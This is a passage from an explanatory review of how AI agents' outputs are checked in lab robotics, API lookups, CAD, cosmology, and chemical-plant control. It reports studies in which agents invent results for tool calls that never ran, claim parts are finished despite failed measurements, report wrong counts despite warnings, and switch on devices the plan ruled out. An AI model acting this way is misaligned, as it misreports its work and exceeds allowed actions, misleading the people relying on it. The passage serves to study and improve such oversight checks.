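(24 + 4.9) / (12 + 4.9) ≈ 1.71,

about 14% too low. Repeating the experiment would have given the same wrong answer, because the seven tips agreed with one another. The agent found the cause by changing which tip was dry, without a person working it out for it.

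In another test, the agent needed a person's help. It was diluting dyes by half at each of 11 steps, but for three of the four dyes the measured dilution factor was only about 1.4 to 1.5 instead of 2. The agent suspected poor mixing. An operator then watched the side-view video, which VERID synchronises with the commands and the state of the twin, and saw dense dye collecting at the bottom of the wells, where the tips drew it up again. The operator also saw that some tips were pressed against the floor of the well, which partly blocked them.

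Small errors at each step compound in a dilution series. Ten steps at a factor of 2 dilute a dye 1,024 times, but ten at 1.45 dilute it only 41 times, leaving it 25 times too strong. After the operator diagnosed the problem, the agent raised the tips by 1.5 millimetres and mixed over the full height of the liquid. The factor rose to between 1.92 and 1.99. At 1.92, ten steps would still leave the dye about 50% too strong.

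In a third test, repeated wells gave different results, and the agents noticed from this that tips were drawing air bubbles from nearly empty source wells. A simulator that only subtracts volumes would miss this problem, because it will allow a draw of 10 microlitres from a well holding 11. The agents dealt with it by setting a minimum volume to leave in the source well.

Delley and colleagues used only water and food dyes, and they did not measure how many faults the simulation misses or how often it rejects a sound plan. Clear, sticky or foaming liquids could cause problems that did not arise in their tests. In *AI智能体自主完成湿实验室闭环测试*, a Chinese newspaper report on the announcement, 张 (2026) notes that Google still calls the system a research prototype and that scientists check the protocols and supervise the robot.

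### What each check can find

The three approaches mostly find different faults:

| Fault | Reading the code | Simulating the bench | Watching the run |
|---|---|---|---|
| One tip for a PCR sample and its control | Yes, with a rule for it | Only with a rule about what each tip has touched | No |
| Eight tips too wide for a trough | Only if the dimensions are available | Yes | Too late |
| Source well empties during the run | Sometimes, by adding up the volumes | Yes, if the starting volume is right | Sometimes, with dye |
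| Liquid left in the tip | No | No | Often with dye, rarely with water |
| Film of dye inside the tips | No | No | Not in these tests |
| Stock solution treated as pure | Only by recalculating from the request | No | No |

The dye film was found only because the agent measured the finished wells and then changed one condition at a time. Catching the wrong stock calculation would instead require an independent calculation or a sample of known concentration on the same plate.

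A missed fault can also undermine later checks. Suppose a well should receive 100 microlitres but gets 60. The twin will record 100 unless a sensor corrects it, and the simulator will approve a draw of 80 from that well. The tip will draw air, and the twin will record this transfer as correct too.

### How one bad well misleads the next round

The closed loop at the New York beamline measured next wherever m + βs was highest, with m the predicted value and s the uncertainty. A chemistry version can use the same rule to look for the highest yield. After a reading y, the prediction becomes

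m = m₀ + [s₀² / (s₀² + σ²)] × (y − m₀),

where m₀ and s₀ are the prediction and uncertainty before the reading, and σ is the measurement noise the program assumes.

In an invented search, every condition starts with a predicted yield of 50% and an uncertainty of 20. The noise is 5 and β is 2. Condition A has a true yield of 80%, but the pipette tip draws air and the measured yield is 5%. Condition C is a similar, untested recipe, and the program assumes a correlation of 0.8 between the yields of A and C.

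| Condition | Reading | m | s | m + 2s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, true yield 80% | 5%, from the bad well | 8 | 5 | 17 |
| B, true yield 60% | 60%, correct | 59 | 5 | 69 |
| C, similar to A | None | 16 | 13 | 41 |
| D, unlike A or B | None | 50 | 20 | 90 |

The program will test D next. If D turns out worse than B, the program will keep returning to B and never retest A. It will also drop C without ever having tested it. If A had measured 80%, C would have scored about 98 and been tested next.

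A falsely high reading does less lasting damage than a falsely low one. If B had received too much reagent and read 95%, the program would have tried it again at once. A second reading of 60% would then have shown that something was wrong, since the two differ by far more than noise could explain. Such a loop tends to recheck false successes but not false failures, so a laboratory should repeat some of its worst results as well as its best, using different tips and wells. If the camera flags a well, the laboratory should record its result as missing, not as zero.

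Rechecking doesn't help if the measurement is biased, as happened in a search for DNA strands that bind to proteins. In *Aptamers as a sandbox for lab-in-the-loop agentic molecular discovery*, Cutts, Coller and colleagues (2026) had agents design the strands, called aptamers, in three rounds. People did the bench work, so the study did not test VERID's robot. They attached a target protein to magnetic beads, added the strands, washed away the loose ones and sequenced what remained.

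For one target, the muscle protein myoglobin, the share of strands that became at least twice as common after washing rose from 6.5% to 12.4% in the second round, but the share of binders that were specific to myoglobin fell from 75.0% to 19.1%. The researchers found this drop by also running the strands against bare beads and beads carrying other proteins. In the group tested this way, 72 of the 89 strands that bound myoglobin also bound something else.

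An agent traced the problem to G-quadruplexes, compact folds that form in guanine-rich DNA. Strands with these folds made up 97% of the nonspecific binders. Those designed for a different protein, thrombin, bound myoglobin about twice as often as strands designed for myoglobin did. In the third round, the agents moved most of the myoglobin designs to other shapes and subtracted the binding to bare beads. Specificity recovered to 72.4%. With bead binding subtracted, the share of new designs that bound myoglobin rose from 3.7% to 33.5%.

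A conventional machine-learning classifier fared worse. Cutts and colleagues trained it on early data that had not been corrected for DNA sticking to bare beads, and it learned to treat runs of guanine as a sign of a good binder. Its predictions on later rounds were worse than guessing. Measuring more strands the same way would have strengthened the mistake, because each measurement would have carried the same bias. Measuring how much DNA stuck to beads with no protein on them removed the bias.

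## Software tools that report success for the wrong request

The researchers searching for DNA binders exposed a biased measurement by repeating it without the protein. In *SilentProbe*, Li, Guo and colleagues (2026) used a similar test on software, sending requests to online services with and without a given argument. If the answer stayed the same, the service was probably ignoring that argument.

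Laboratory agents look up chemical data and search the literature through application programming interfaces (APIs), which let one program send requests to another. A wrong answer from a lookup can become a setting in the next experiment, even though the lookup itself doesn't operate any equipment.

### A filter that did nothing

Li and colleagues sent four requests to a commercial service that finds people by job and employer. The service takes a range as two numbers separated by a comma, so "51,200" means 51 to 200 employees.

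| Seniority | Company size | Results |
|---|---|---|
| vp | 51,200 | 28,417 |
| vice_president | 51,200 | 0 |
| vp | 51-200 | 160,884 |
| vp | Left out | 160,884 |

All four requests returned the standard HTTP success code. When the size filter was written with a hyphen, the count was the same as with no size filter, so the service had accepted the argument and then ignored it. If the comma version is right, about 82% of the people in the longer list work at companies of the wrong size. An empty result might make someone suspicious, but a list of 160,884 names looks like a normal answer.

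Li and colleagues automated the comparison to see how common this is. For each parameter, they sent a request without it, one with a valid value and one with a slightly altered value, such as a synonym or a different separator. They compared the number of results and the first five rows. They sent the request without the parameter twice because some databases change between calls. They scored 219 altered requests to services from 27 vendors.

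Some services understood the altered value anyway. When a service did not, the outcome depended on where the vendor had stated the rule. All 111 requests produced an error when the schema contained the rule in a form that software can check, such as a list of allowed values. But 44 of 61 requests failed silently when the rule appeared only in a sentence of the description.

This contrast is limited evidence about the vendors because the researchers reached them all through one gateway, Monid, whose validator raised 110 of the 111 errors before the request got to the vendor. Those vendors might have dropped the bad values too. The researchers are affiliated with the company behind Monid. The rate of 44 in 61 comes from deliberately altered requests to cheap, read-only services, so it can't be used as the failure rate of ordinary requests. But it does show that a validator can't enforce a rule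 that exists only in prose.

Li and colleagues examined 2,501 public API descriptions and found that 40% had at least one constraint that appeared only in prose. The missing unit in the Model Context Protocol is one such constraint. A pump tool could take the unit as a separate argument with a short list of allowed values. The model could then send 30 with "mL/h", and ordinary code would convert it.

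A better model would not solve the problem, because nobody has published the full list of accepted terms. The people-search service accepts at least eighteen terms for a person's department, but its description gives only one, "executive", as an example. Twelve models from eight families chose an invalid term in all 88 scored attempts. When the researchers added the accepted terms to the schema, failures fell to 0 of 89.

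That fix would not help when a service has no term for what the user wants. The terms that Li and colleagues recovered by trial and error include none for engineering, so a model asked for engineers would still have to use a near match. They saw this happen on a car-sales service whose description mentions only used and new cars. When asked for certified pre-owned cars, the models requested "used" in all 23 attempts and received plausible rows that answered the wrong request. Removing the filter would not expose this mistake, because the service did apply the filter for used cars.

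The models rarely recovered from an empty result. In 94 complete runs that ended with no rows, they tried another value 11 times and never found one that worked. One tried "information security", then "security", then "cybersecurity", but the accepted term was "it". Another removed the filter and received 42,619,384 rows. In 41% of the 94 runs the agent told the user that no such people existed, and in 12% it invented a figure. Most answers expressed some doubt, but the user then has to investigate with less information than the agent had.

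Li and colleagues also point out that simulated services cannot reveal this fault, because a simulator follows the documentation and ignored arguments are never documented. Plant simulators that model a machine's intended behaviour have a similar limit.

### Checking a count with two more queries

Dip, Ouyang and Motlhabi (2026), in *Invariant-Aware Harness Enforcement to Protect LLM Agents from Silent API Failures*, found that 11 of 15 public research APIs accepted at least one plausible mistake without returning an error. Ignored filters made some counts far too large, in one case by a factor of 691.

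Their system, SilentGuard, makes the harness test each count before the agent can use it. Suppose an agent asks a catalogue for human liver samples. The samples that match the tissue filter and those that don't must add up to all the human samples:

N(human and liver) + N(human and not liver) = N(human).

The harness sends the two extra queries itself. In this invented catalogue, 100 samples are human and 30 of those are from the liver.

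| What the service does | Human and liver | Human and not liver | Human | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Works correctly | 30 | 70 | 100 | Passes, and 30 is right |
| Ignores the tissue filter | 100 | 100 | 100 | Fails, and 100 is wrong |
| Ignores the word "not" | 30 | 30 | 100 | Fails, although 30 is right |
| Works, but 10 samples have no tissue listed | 30 | 60 | 100 | Fails, although 30 is right |
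| Counts "liver tumour" as liver | 45 | 55 | 100 | Passes, although 45 is wrong |
| Counts every sample twice | 60 | 140 | 200 | Passes, although 60 is wrong |

The check therefore catches answers that contradict one another but misses errors that the service makes consistently. It would also pass if the agent had asked for kidney instead of liver or left out a filter.

The harness withholds any count that fails the check twice. Dip and colleagues compared this with less strict measures on a catalogue of 400 records, using faults that return the same wrong count every time. The percentages are the share of runs in which the agent reported a wrong count.

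| | Seven open-weight models (average) | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-5.6 Terra | GPT-5.6 Luna |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No check | 74.0% | 89.4% | 62.3% | 59.0% |
| Harness warns the agent | 70.1% | 11.3% | 53.9% | 63.2% |
| Warning, and permission to answer "cannot be determined" | 18.2% | 2.3% | 35.9% | 45.1% |
| Harness withholds the count | 1.7% | 0.0% | 0.2% | 1.4% |

The agents registered the warnings but still gave the number. On the open-weight models, stated confidence fell from 1.00 to 0.43 after a warning, and 40% of the wrong answers mentioned the warning. GPT-5.6 Sol responded to warnings much better than the others, so a more capable model may help, but Sol was also the most likely to report a wrong count when there was no warning.

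SilentGuard works mainly by having the agent withhold an answer. On the open-weight models, the agent said it could not determine the count in 96% of the runs with a fault, and correct answers fell from 16.4% to 2.4%. Accuracy on tasks without a fault stayed at 84.9%.

The 1.7% also applies only to faults that the check was designed to detect. The researchers wrote six new fault types after freezing the method and ran them through the harness without a model. The harness reduced wrong answers from 132 to 53 of 216, but it withheld 122 counts, 43 of which would have been right. A version that tried to repair the count instead of withholding it gave 102 wrong answers and labelled 49 wrong repairs as verified.

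Dip and colleagues tested the open-weight models on nine real APIs, using documentation with one filter name changed. The agents reported a wrong count 89.8% of the time. SilentGuard reduced this to 21.3%, but a simpler check that only rejects parameters missing from the API's published list alone reduced it to 21.0%. The simpler check also raised correct answers from 3.5% to about 71%, because an agent that learns its filter name is invalid can look for the right one. A laboratory should probably start with that check.

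Checking parameter names against a list doesn't detect a bad value, though. When the documentation gave the wrong date format for iNaturalist, a database of wildlife sightings, the parameter name was valid but every answer was wrong. Another check changes the filter's value and tests whether the count changes. It reduced wrong answers to 20%, mostly by making the agent abstain. The rerun suggested earlier for the minimum step at the New York beamline works the same way.

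These checks suit searches because an extra query changes nothing, but they don't transfer directly to commands. When Dip and colleagues sent every call twice, the agents made an average of 2.36 repeat bookings, payments or messages per run.

### Results from calls that never ran

An agent may report a result even if the service never received the request. This happened at the Advanced Photon Source, as described earlier, when a gateway dropped tool calls. *Measuring What Tool-Using LLM Agents Actually Do* (Gurram, 2026), a preprint first posted in April 2026 and since revised, measured how often 13 older models did this with simulated calendar, weather, medical and shopping tools.

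Gurram used a fixed rule to flag runs that gave a confident result with no tool output behind it. The rate ranged from 0% of runs for GPT-4o and Qwen2.5-7B to 38.5% for Gemini 2.0 Flash and 42.5% for Hermes-3-Llama-3.1-8B. These rates are probably underestimates, because the rule missed about a third of the cases that a language model flagged.

The harness caused many of the missing tool calls. In 462 of 469 runs in which no tool call ran, the commercial models had written a call and a final answer in the same reply. The harness read the final answer first and ended the task, so it never ran the call. Qwen2.5-14B made tool calls in 61% of runs in this harness and in 93.5% when it used its built-in function-calling format. A harness could prevent most of these cases by cutting off the reply after the call, or by rejecting the answer, as the Advanced Photon Source's harness does.

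The choice of harness also affects comparisons between models. In an earlier version of the study, Gemini 2.0 Flash called hardly any tools, so Gurram had almost no calls to plant errors in. This made the model seem to reject 95% of the planted errors. Gurram withdrew several claims after discovering problems of this kind.

People also had trouble recognising the invented results. Three annotators judged 100 runs and agreed unanimously on 91. They had only short task descriptions, such as "Weather analysis for Mumbai", and not the values the tools should have returned. Gurram then wrote a program that recomputes the correct values. It disagreed with the annotators' majority on 18 runs. The recomputed values supported the program's judgement in 16 of these, and the other two were unclear. In eight of the 18, no tool had run. A reviewer who sees only a fluent answer has little evidence for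 judging whether it is correct, so an approval screen should show the tool's actual output.

### Valid parts with the wrong dimensions

In computer-aided design (CAD), the software usually runs an agent's code as written, but the code may describe the wrong part. In *Done Is Not Correct*, Rodrigues, Rodrigues and G (2026) gave agents 13 written specifications for mechanical parts, such as a flange with a ring of bolt holes or a stepped shaft. The agents wrote Python code, and a geometry kernel, the software that builds the solid, measured the result exactly. The researchers turned the specifications into 122 checks on dimensions, hole positions, volume and similar properties.

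An attempt counted as a silent failure if it produced a valid solid, the agent said it was done and at least one check failed. Claude Haiku 4.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6, DeepSeek V3.2 and Qwen3.7-Max each tried every task three times, which makes 156 attempts for each of three arrangements:

- Single attempt. The agent writes the code once and gets no feedback.
- Measure before claiming. The harness runs the code and returns the kernel's measurements, but not the pass marks. It refuses any claim of completion until the agent has seen measurements of its latest code.
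- Planner, coder and checker. One model plays all three roles, and the checker decides from the measurements whether the part is finished.

| Number of attempts, out of 156 | Single attempt | Measure before claiming | Planner, coder and checker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Part is correct | 100 | 121 | 96 |
| Agent claims completion | 153 | 126 | 89 |
| Claim is correct | 98 | 121 | 85 |
| Silent failure | 22 | 5 | 4 |

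In the single-attempt arrangement, the code for another 33 claims produced no valid solid, though anyone who opened the file would notice. The agents' stated confidence averaged 0.97 over all the single attempts, so it was little help in spotting failures.

The separate checker prevented about as many silent failures as the measurement rule, but had worse side effects. It held back 11 correct parts, and in 53 attempts the team never produced a valid solid. Rodrigues and colleagues suggest that the coder crashed more often because it received the checker's comments instead of the raw measurements.

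Partway through the study, the researchers found that their harness let an agent send new code and claim completion in the same message, so it could declare a part finished before anyone had measured it. They closed this loophole and ran the measurement arrangement again. Later they repeated it with the old rule and the same feedback, to find out whether the measurements or the rule had made the difference. There were 14 silent failures under the old rule and 5 under the new one. That gap could still be chance (p = 0.056), and half of the old-rule runs took place three months later than the others. But 68% of completion claims were correct under the old rule and 96% under the new one, a difference that is hard to attribute to chance.

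The grader was faulty too, because it did not check how deep holes were. It had passed an 8-millimetre-thick plate whose holes should have gone right through but were only 5 millimetres deep. With stricter checks, 18 of 519 stored results changed from pass to fail, and none changed from fail to pass. The old grader had missed 17 of the 48 silent failures in that collection.

The measurement rule requires only that the agent receive the measurements, so the agent can still disregard them. One part needed a 20-millimetre bore through its full 30-millimetre length. DeepSeek V3.2 made a bore 15 millimetres long, and the kernel reported that length. In its final message, the agent noted that the bore was half the required length, then declared the part done. Conventional code that compared the two lengths would have stopped the agent, but someone has to enter the required length in that code.

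That step can be hard when the request is ambiguous. One specification described an L-shaped bracket with a 60 × 40 millimetre base and a wall 8 millimetres thick. The bracket is 40 millimetres deep if the wall stands within the base and 48 if it stands outside. The grader used 40, but an engineer who scored parts without seeing the grader's verdicts used 48. This task produced 13 of the 31 silent failures across the three arrangements. Without it, the counts fall to 16, 2 and 0 of 144, so the ambiguity doesn't explain the benefit of measuring. In a workshop, the agent should still have asked the customer which reading was intended.

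### Plausible results with no exact reference

A geometry kernel can check a bore by measuring it, but a new scientific result has no such reference to check against. *Plausible but Wrong* (Rawat, 2026) tested CMBAgent, an agent system for cosmology, on 18 tasks. On single calculations, CMBAgent scored 0.85 when it could retrieve background information about the field and about 0 when it could not. Rawat also describes this as a roughly sixfold improvement, which would put the lower score nearer 0.14. When CMBAgent failed without the background information, it usually wrote code that ran properly but returned a believable wrong number.

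CMBAgent also failed on longer tasks where the data could not determine the answer. For example, if a measurement fixes only the product of two unknown quantities, ab = 6, then a = 2 and b = 3 fit the data exactly as well as a = 1 and b = 6. A sound analyst would report that the data cannot determine either value. CMBAgent missed such relationships and reported physically inconsistent estimates as valid results. It did not volunteer a warning about known problems in its own output in any of the tasks.

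Background information fixes the first kind of error, which occurs because the model lacks knowledge. To detect the other kind, the harness could start the fit from several values of a and b. If the runs end at different values and fit equally well, the data do not determine a and b. Researchers can also generate artificial data from values they choose and check whether the agent recovers those values.

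### When the wrong answer becomes the next input

Mukherjee (2026), in *An AI agent made a tiny drug R&D mistake*, describes a chemistry agent that made an error and carried on. The case began with a routine question about whether a molecule had a known hepatobiliary (liver, gallbladder or bile duct) side effect. Mukherjee asks what happens when the next decision is based on a wrong answer.

An agent can get a question like this wrong because of the tool or the model. In a hypothetical case, the database lists the effect as "liver injury". The agent searches for "hepatobiliary" and receives an empty list with a success code, as the people-search users did with "vice_president". It concludes that the molecule is safe for the liver, ranks it above a better candidate and looks up a supplier. Each step after the search follows logically from the false result. The same errors would follow if the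 database returned "liver injury" but the model failed to recognise it as a hepatobiliary effect.

*Masked Diffusion Language Agents for Tool-Integrated Chemical Reasoning* (2026) gives an example. An agent had to predict the main product of a reaction, check how it had written the molecule down and then calculate several properties. It predicted a faulty product and did not correct it, so the later calculations described the wrong molecule. A different type of agent, which plans the whole answer before acting, inserted a check first. This is a single case, so it can't show how often either agent would succeed.

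Some errors survive several checks because related molecules have so much in common. Isomers contain the same atoms in a different arrangement. In *Crucible* (2026), a test of 14 models on chemistry research tasks, the most common error in analysing results was to give the right formula but the wrong isomer. For example, propene and water with an acid catalyst mainly form propan-2-ol. If an agent predicts propan-1-ol instead, the error spreads like this:

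| Step | With the wrong product | With the right product | What a check at this step would find |
|---|---|---|---|
| Product | Propan-1-ol | Propan-2-ol | An error, if it knows the reaction |
| Formula | C₃H₈O | C₃H₈O | Nothing |
| Mass of one mole | 60.1 g | 60.1 g | Nothing |
| Boiling point | 97 °C | 82 °C | Nothing, because the lookup is correct for propan-1-ol |
| Distillation | Expected near 97 °C | Liquid boils near 82 °C | An error, if someone compares the two temperatures |

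The database and the calculator both work correctly here, so testing them would not reveal the error. Chemistry software can also introduce such errors. *Molecular LLM Agents* (2026), a survey of the field, lists lost stereochemistry among the typical faults. This happens when a file conversion drops the information about how a molecule's atoms are arranged in space. The name and formula may still look right, even though the file now describes a different or less specific molecule.

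### Telling a model fault from a tool fault

Gurram ran an experiment in which the harness let the model write its first tool call, then secretly changed one argument before running it, for instance from London to Manchester. The new value was valid, so the tool returned the weather for Manchester without an error. Someone could easily blame the model for this silent parameter change, although the harness made it.

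Gurram compared 1,085 pairs of runs that used the same task and model, one with the change and one without. The share of wrong final answers was 52.4% without the change and 74.5% with it. Where the altered call ran without an error, the share rose from 26.3% to 71.0%. The change turned 286 correct outcomes into wrong ones, and in 157 of those the agent never repeated the call with the right value. A user who saw only the final answer would probably blame the model, but in 152 of the 157 the model had written the correct arguments. The model was still partly responsible, since it could have detected that the reply was about the wrong city.

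To find the cause, an engineer can follow the request through the system and look for the first point where it changes.

| Where it goes wrong | What to compare | What is likely to help |
|---|---|---|
| The model writes the wrong argument | The user's request and the call | Better background information, a list of allowed values, or a second reading of the request |
| The harness does not run the call | Calls written and calls run | Reject any answer that arrives with an unfinished call |
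| The harness or driver changes the argument | The argument written and the argument run | Fix the code, and return an error instead of substituting a value |
| The service ignores the argument | Results with and without it | Reject unknown names and values, or withhold the result |
| The model misreads a correct result | The returned value and the claim | Make the comparison in ordinary code |

The categories overlap in practice. The models sent the people-search service a department it didn't recognise, but the vendor had hidden the list of valid departments and the service returned success anyway. Li and colleagues fixed this by adding the list to the schema; training or replacing the model would have been an expensive alternative. A stricter schema would not have prevented the half-length bore, because the tool reported the right number and the model disregarded it.

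All of this requires a log of both the arguments the model wrote and the arguments the tool received. Gurram had such logs for the commercial models. Only the final answers survived for the open-weight models, so Gurram had to leave those models out of the comparison.

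## Industrial process control: checking an agent's settings before the plant receives them

In a chemical plant, a reactor with a wrong setting can overheat in minutes, possibly before engineers can use a log to find where the setting changed and repair the fault. Some research groups have therefore built agents whose settings must work on a simulated plant before the real one receives them.

### Controllers, setpoints and the safety system

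The lowest layer of a plant's control consists of fast automatic controllers. Each one reads a sensor and adjusts a valve, pump or heater. Many follow a PID rule (proportional, integral, derivative):

u = Kₚe + Kᵢ ∫ e dt + K_d de/dt,

where u is the command to the valve and e is the gap between the setpoint and the measurement. The rule responds to the present gap, the gap accumulated so far and the speed at which the gap is changing. The three constants, called gains, determine how strongly it responds to each.

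Operators or supervisory software choose the setpoints in the layer above the controllers. A separate safety system shuts the process down if it detects dangerous conditions, such as a temperature past a fixed limit, whatever the controllers are doing. It should have its own sensors, because a shared thermometer stuck at a safe reading would give both the controller and the safety system the same false temperature.

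A language model takes seconds to respond, so researchers usually place the agent in the middle layer, where it changes setpoints and leaves fast control to the PID controllers.

### Propose, simulate, validate, ask again

Vyas and Mercangöz (2025), in *Autonomous Control Leveraging LLMs*, built a framework of this kind at Imperial College London. A year later Vyas, Gill and colleagues (2026), in *From Detection to Action*, extended it to handle faults in simulated plants. The newer version works as follows:

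1. Conventional monitoring software detects a fault and passes on what kind it is.
2. A language model chooses a recovery path, meaning the operating states that the plant should pass through. It works from an extract of a database of the plant's equipment, limits and permitted transitions.
3. A second call to the model turns the path into commands, such as opening a valve or lowering a setpoint.
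4. A digital twin of the plant runs the commands with the fault included.
5. Ordinary code checks the simulated result against the operating limits, the required recovery time and the speed at which valves and pumps can move. It also checks the interlocks, rules that block a command unless some condition holds.
6. If a check fails, the harness tells the model which one and asks for a new plan.
7. If everything passes, the plant receives the commands. If the retries or the time run out, the safety system takes over.

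In the 2025 version, language models also validated the settings, by calling a checking tool and reporting its result. One prompt instructed the model to verify that the heater outputs were between 0 and 30, but gave no unit. The limit was 0.3 watts, so the 30 was probably a percentage of the heaters' 1-watt maximum. Another prompt supplied the limits separately. Ordinary code is easier to test for this kind of error.

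Vyas and Mercangöz describe handing over to a cautious fallback or a human operator when the retries run out, but their tests used the last or best proposal instead. On a real plant, that would mean running a plan that had failed its checks.

### First tests: random maps and two heaters

In the first of the 2025 tests, each model had to find a route from a faulty state to normal operation on a map of possible operating states. The maps were random, with 4 to 25 states and up to 300 permitted transitions. GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini always found a valid route within five retries. Llama 3.2, a small open-weight model, found one for 25% of the largest maps on its first attempt and for only 30% after retries. Several models used most of their retries on routes that the prompt had told them to avoid. An ordinary search algorithm solves such maps exactly, so the test is better evidence about the effect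 of retries than about the need for a language model.

The second test used real equipment, two small laboratory heaters with a fan cooling one of them. The agent had to hold their average temperature at a setpoint by choosing each heater's power for the next 30 seconds. A decision took 34 seconds on average and up to 73, so the average decision took longer than the period it covered. The temperatures kept changing during each decision, and the outdated readings led to more retries. On a digital twin, which the researchers paused while the model worked, the average decision time fell to 12 seconds.

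Vyas and Mercangöz describe the agent's temperature control as similar to a PID controller's. On the real heaters, GPT-3.5 had an average error of 1.03 degrees, compared with 0.76 for PID. The gap was wider on the digital twin, where the average error was 0.62 degrees for GPT-3.5 and 0.21 for PID.

### Faults in a mixing unit and a reactor

In the 2026 study, Vyas and colleagues simulated a mixing unit, in which pumps move liquid between four tanks, and a stirred reactor, in which three PID controllers regulate the feed flow, liquid level and temperature. They injected each fault ten times per model.

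| Simulated fault | GPT-4.1-mini succeeded | GPT-4o-mini succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| Mixing unit: pump fails | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| Mixing unit: pump weakens | 10 of 10 | 5 of 10 |
| Mixing unit: clogging | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| Mixing unit: sensor fault | 10 of 10 | 6 of 10 |
| Mixing unit: leak | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| Reactor: deposits weaken the cooling | 8 of 10 | 9 of 10 |
| Reactor: outlet pump weakens | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
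| Reactor: cooling valve stuck nearly closed | 10 of 10 | 4 of 10 |

The two models' published totals for the mixing unit are 60 of 60 and 51 of 60, but the five faults account for only 50 runs per model. The other ten may be the fault-free trials that the researchers ran first. Both models are small and well behind current ones, so the rates are weak evidence of what a model could do today.

When deposits weakened the reactor's cooling, the PID controller opened the cooling valve fully, but the temperature still rose past its normal safety threshold. The agent solved the problem by lowering the feed setpoint. Less reactant entered, so the reaction gave off less heat and the reactor stabilised at a lower output. The PID controller could not have done this because it adjusts only the cooling valve.

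GPT-4o-mini's failures with the weakened pump resemble the microscope agent's "sleepwalking". GPT-4o-mini switched on every device the recovery required, but often also switched on the main pump, which the chosen path ruled out. In all, 71 of its 184 switch-on commands were unwanted. Vyas and colleagues suggest letting the model choose only from devices on the chosen path, which a few lines of ordinary code could enforce.

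In the reactor tests, the researchers counted a run as a failure if five retries did not produce an acceptable plan. A fixed fallback policy then took control and the simulated reactor could keep working, so a failure does not mean that the plant was damaged.

The retries helped one model much more than the other. With the cooling valve stuck, GPT-4.1-mini typically needed about two retries and always succeeded. GPT-4o-mini succeeded at once in four runs and never recovered in the other six. If each new attempt had been an independent 40% chance, five retries would have failed only

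0.6⁵ ≈ 8%

of the time. The model was evidently repeating the same misunderstanding, and telling it which limit it had broken did not correct that. A harness could hand over sooner when successive proposals fail the same check.

The time available for retries depends on the process. A reactor that is 10 °C below its shutdown limit and warming by 0.1 °C per second has 100 seconds left. GPT-4.1-mini's reactor runs took 52 seconds on average, so the agent would usually finish in time. At 0.3 °C per second, only 33 seconds remain, and the safety system would probably act first. Human approval is also limited by time. A chemist can review each experiment before it starts, but an overheating reactor may reach its shutdown limit before an operator finishes reading a plan.

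### A simulation filter for a roll-to-roll line

Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *An LLM-Assisted Multi-Agent Control Framework for Roll-to-Roll Manufacturing Systems*, gave their agents more authority. The agents adjust the controller's gains as well as selecting the type of controller. A roll-to-roll machine passes a long strip of film over a series of rollers to print or coat it, and changes in tension can wrinkle or damage the strip. The tension T between two rollers depends mainly on the difference in their speeds, v₁ and v₂:

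dT/dt ≈ (EA / L)(v₂ − v₁),

where EA is the strip's stiffness and L is the distance between the rollers. With a stiffness of 2,200 newtons and a distance of 1.2 metres, a difference of 1 millimetre per second raises the tension by about 1.8 newtons every second.

After trying a controller on the machine, the agent compares the measured tension with the simulation, suggests a cause for any difference and proposes new gains. The machine receives them only if they pass three tests in the simulator:

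- The motors' torques, and the speed at which the torques change, stay within their limits.
- The new gains perform better than the current ones.
- The tension stays within a tolerance even when the simulator's physical values vary over a set range.

The researchers deliberately gave the simulator wrong values. The simulated strip was too stiff and the rollers were too close together, so the same speed difference raised the tension by 2.4 newtons per second. The simulated friction was two thirds of the correct value.

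The first controller, designed on this simulator, left errors of more than 3 newtons in four of the six spans. Two rounds of changes reduced the overall root-mean-square error from 2.36 to 1.04 newtons. In a second test, where the line sped up tenfold, three rounds reduced the error from 1.67 to 0.29 newtons. A standard model-predictive controller had errors of 1.62 newtons in the first test and 1.01 in the second, but Li and colleagues do not report giving it the same rounds of adjustment.

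The wrong simulator was therefore still useful for comparing one set of gains with another. But the first controller had also done well in that simulator, and only measurements from the target machine showed how badly it performed. Li and colleagues say the filter ensures "zero unsafe deployments", but that can be true only for dangers the simulator reproduces.

### When the simulator shares the agent's mistake

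A plant simulator, like the simulated pipetting bench, misses whatever nobody has modelled. Vyas and colleagues point out that this includes any new kind of fault.

A second problem is that the agent and the simulator can rely on the same information. In the 2026 framework, software fills the agent's plant database from the twin's data and models. A wrong value in the twin can therefore cause errors in both the model's plan and the simulation that tests it.

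Suppose a cooling jacket's capacity is recorded as 100 kilowatts, but deposits have reduced it to 70. The agent proposes a feed rate that releases 90 kilowatts of heat. The simulator predicts a steady temperature, and the validator approves the feed rate. In the real reactor, the jacket fails to remove 20 of those kilowatts. If the reactor holds 1,000 kilograms of a liquid similar to water, it starts warming at about 17 °C per hour.

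Neither retries nor a fallback that starts only when no plan passes would help, because the first plan passed. The separate safety system would stop the process once the temperature reached its limit, provided it measures the temperature itself.

The harness could react sooner by comparing the reactor's temperature with the prediction that justified the plan. After ten minutes the reactor would be about 3 °C warmer than predicted, which is enough to withdraw the plan and go back to a lower feed rate. Simulating the plan for a range of cooling capacities would stop it before it reached the reactor, but only if the range extended down to 70 kilowatts, where the plan would fail.

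Two checks that rely on the same source also offer less protection than their separate error rates suggest. If an agent's plans are unsafe 5% of the time and the simulator independently misses 5% of those, 0.25% of all plans are unsafe and approved. But if a shared record is wrong in 2% of cases, and each error leads the agent to write an unsafe plan and the simulator to approve it, at least 2% of all plans are unsafe and approved, however well both work otherwise.

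Retries can make unsafe approvals more likely. If 60% of proposals are unsafe and the check misses 5% of those, a single attempt has a 3% chance of an unsafe approval. Allowing up to six attempts raises the chance to almost 7%, because the model can submit another plan after each rejection, and the check may miss an unsafe one.

The heater experiment linked the proposal and its assessment even more closely, because its prompts asked the language model to predict the temperatures 30 seconds ahead. Vyas and Mercangöz found that these predictions could ignore heat loss or treat the 30 seconds as one step. In one comparison with the correct equations, the model's prediction was 0.1 degrees too high after 3 seconds and 3.3 degrees too high after 30. A check that used the model's own prediction would have approved power settings based on the same faulty physics.

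### When a wrong setting does only limited harm

No simulator catches everything, so it also matters how far a wrong setting can push the plant. Du and Chan (2026), in *Large Language Models in the Loop*, a survey of language models in control systems, approach this with the mathematics that engineers use for controllers connected by unreliable networks. They treat the model as a slow supervisor that sends a parameter θ, such as a setpoint, to a fast controller. The parameter in force at time t is

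θ̂(t) = q(θ(tₖ)),

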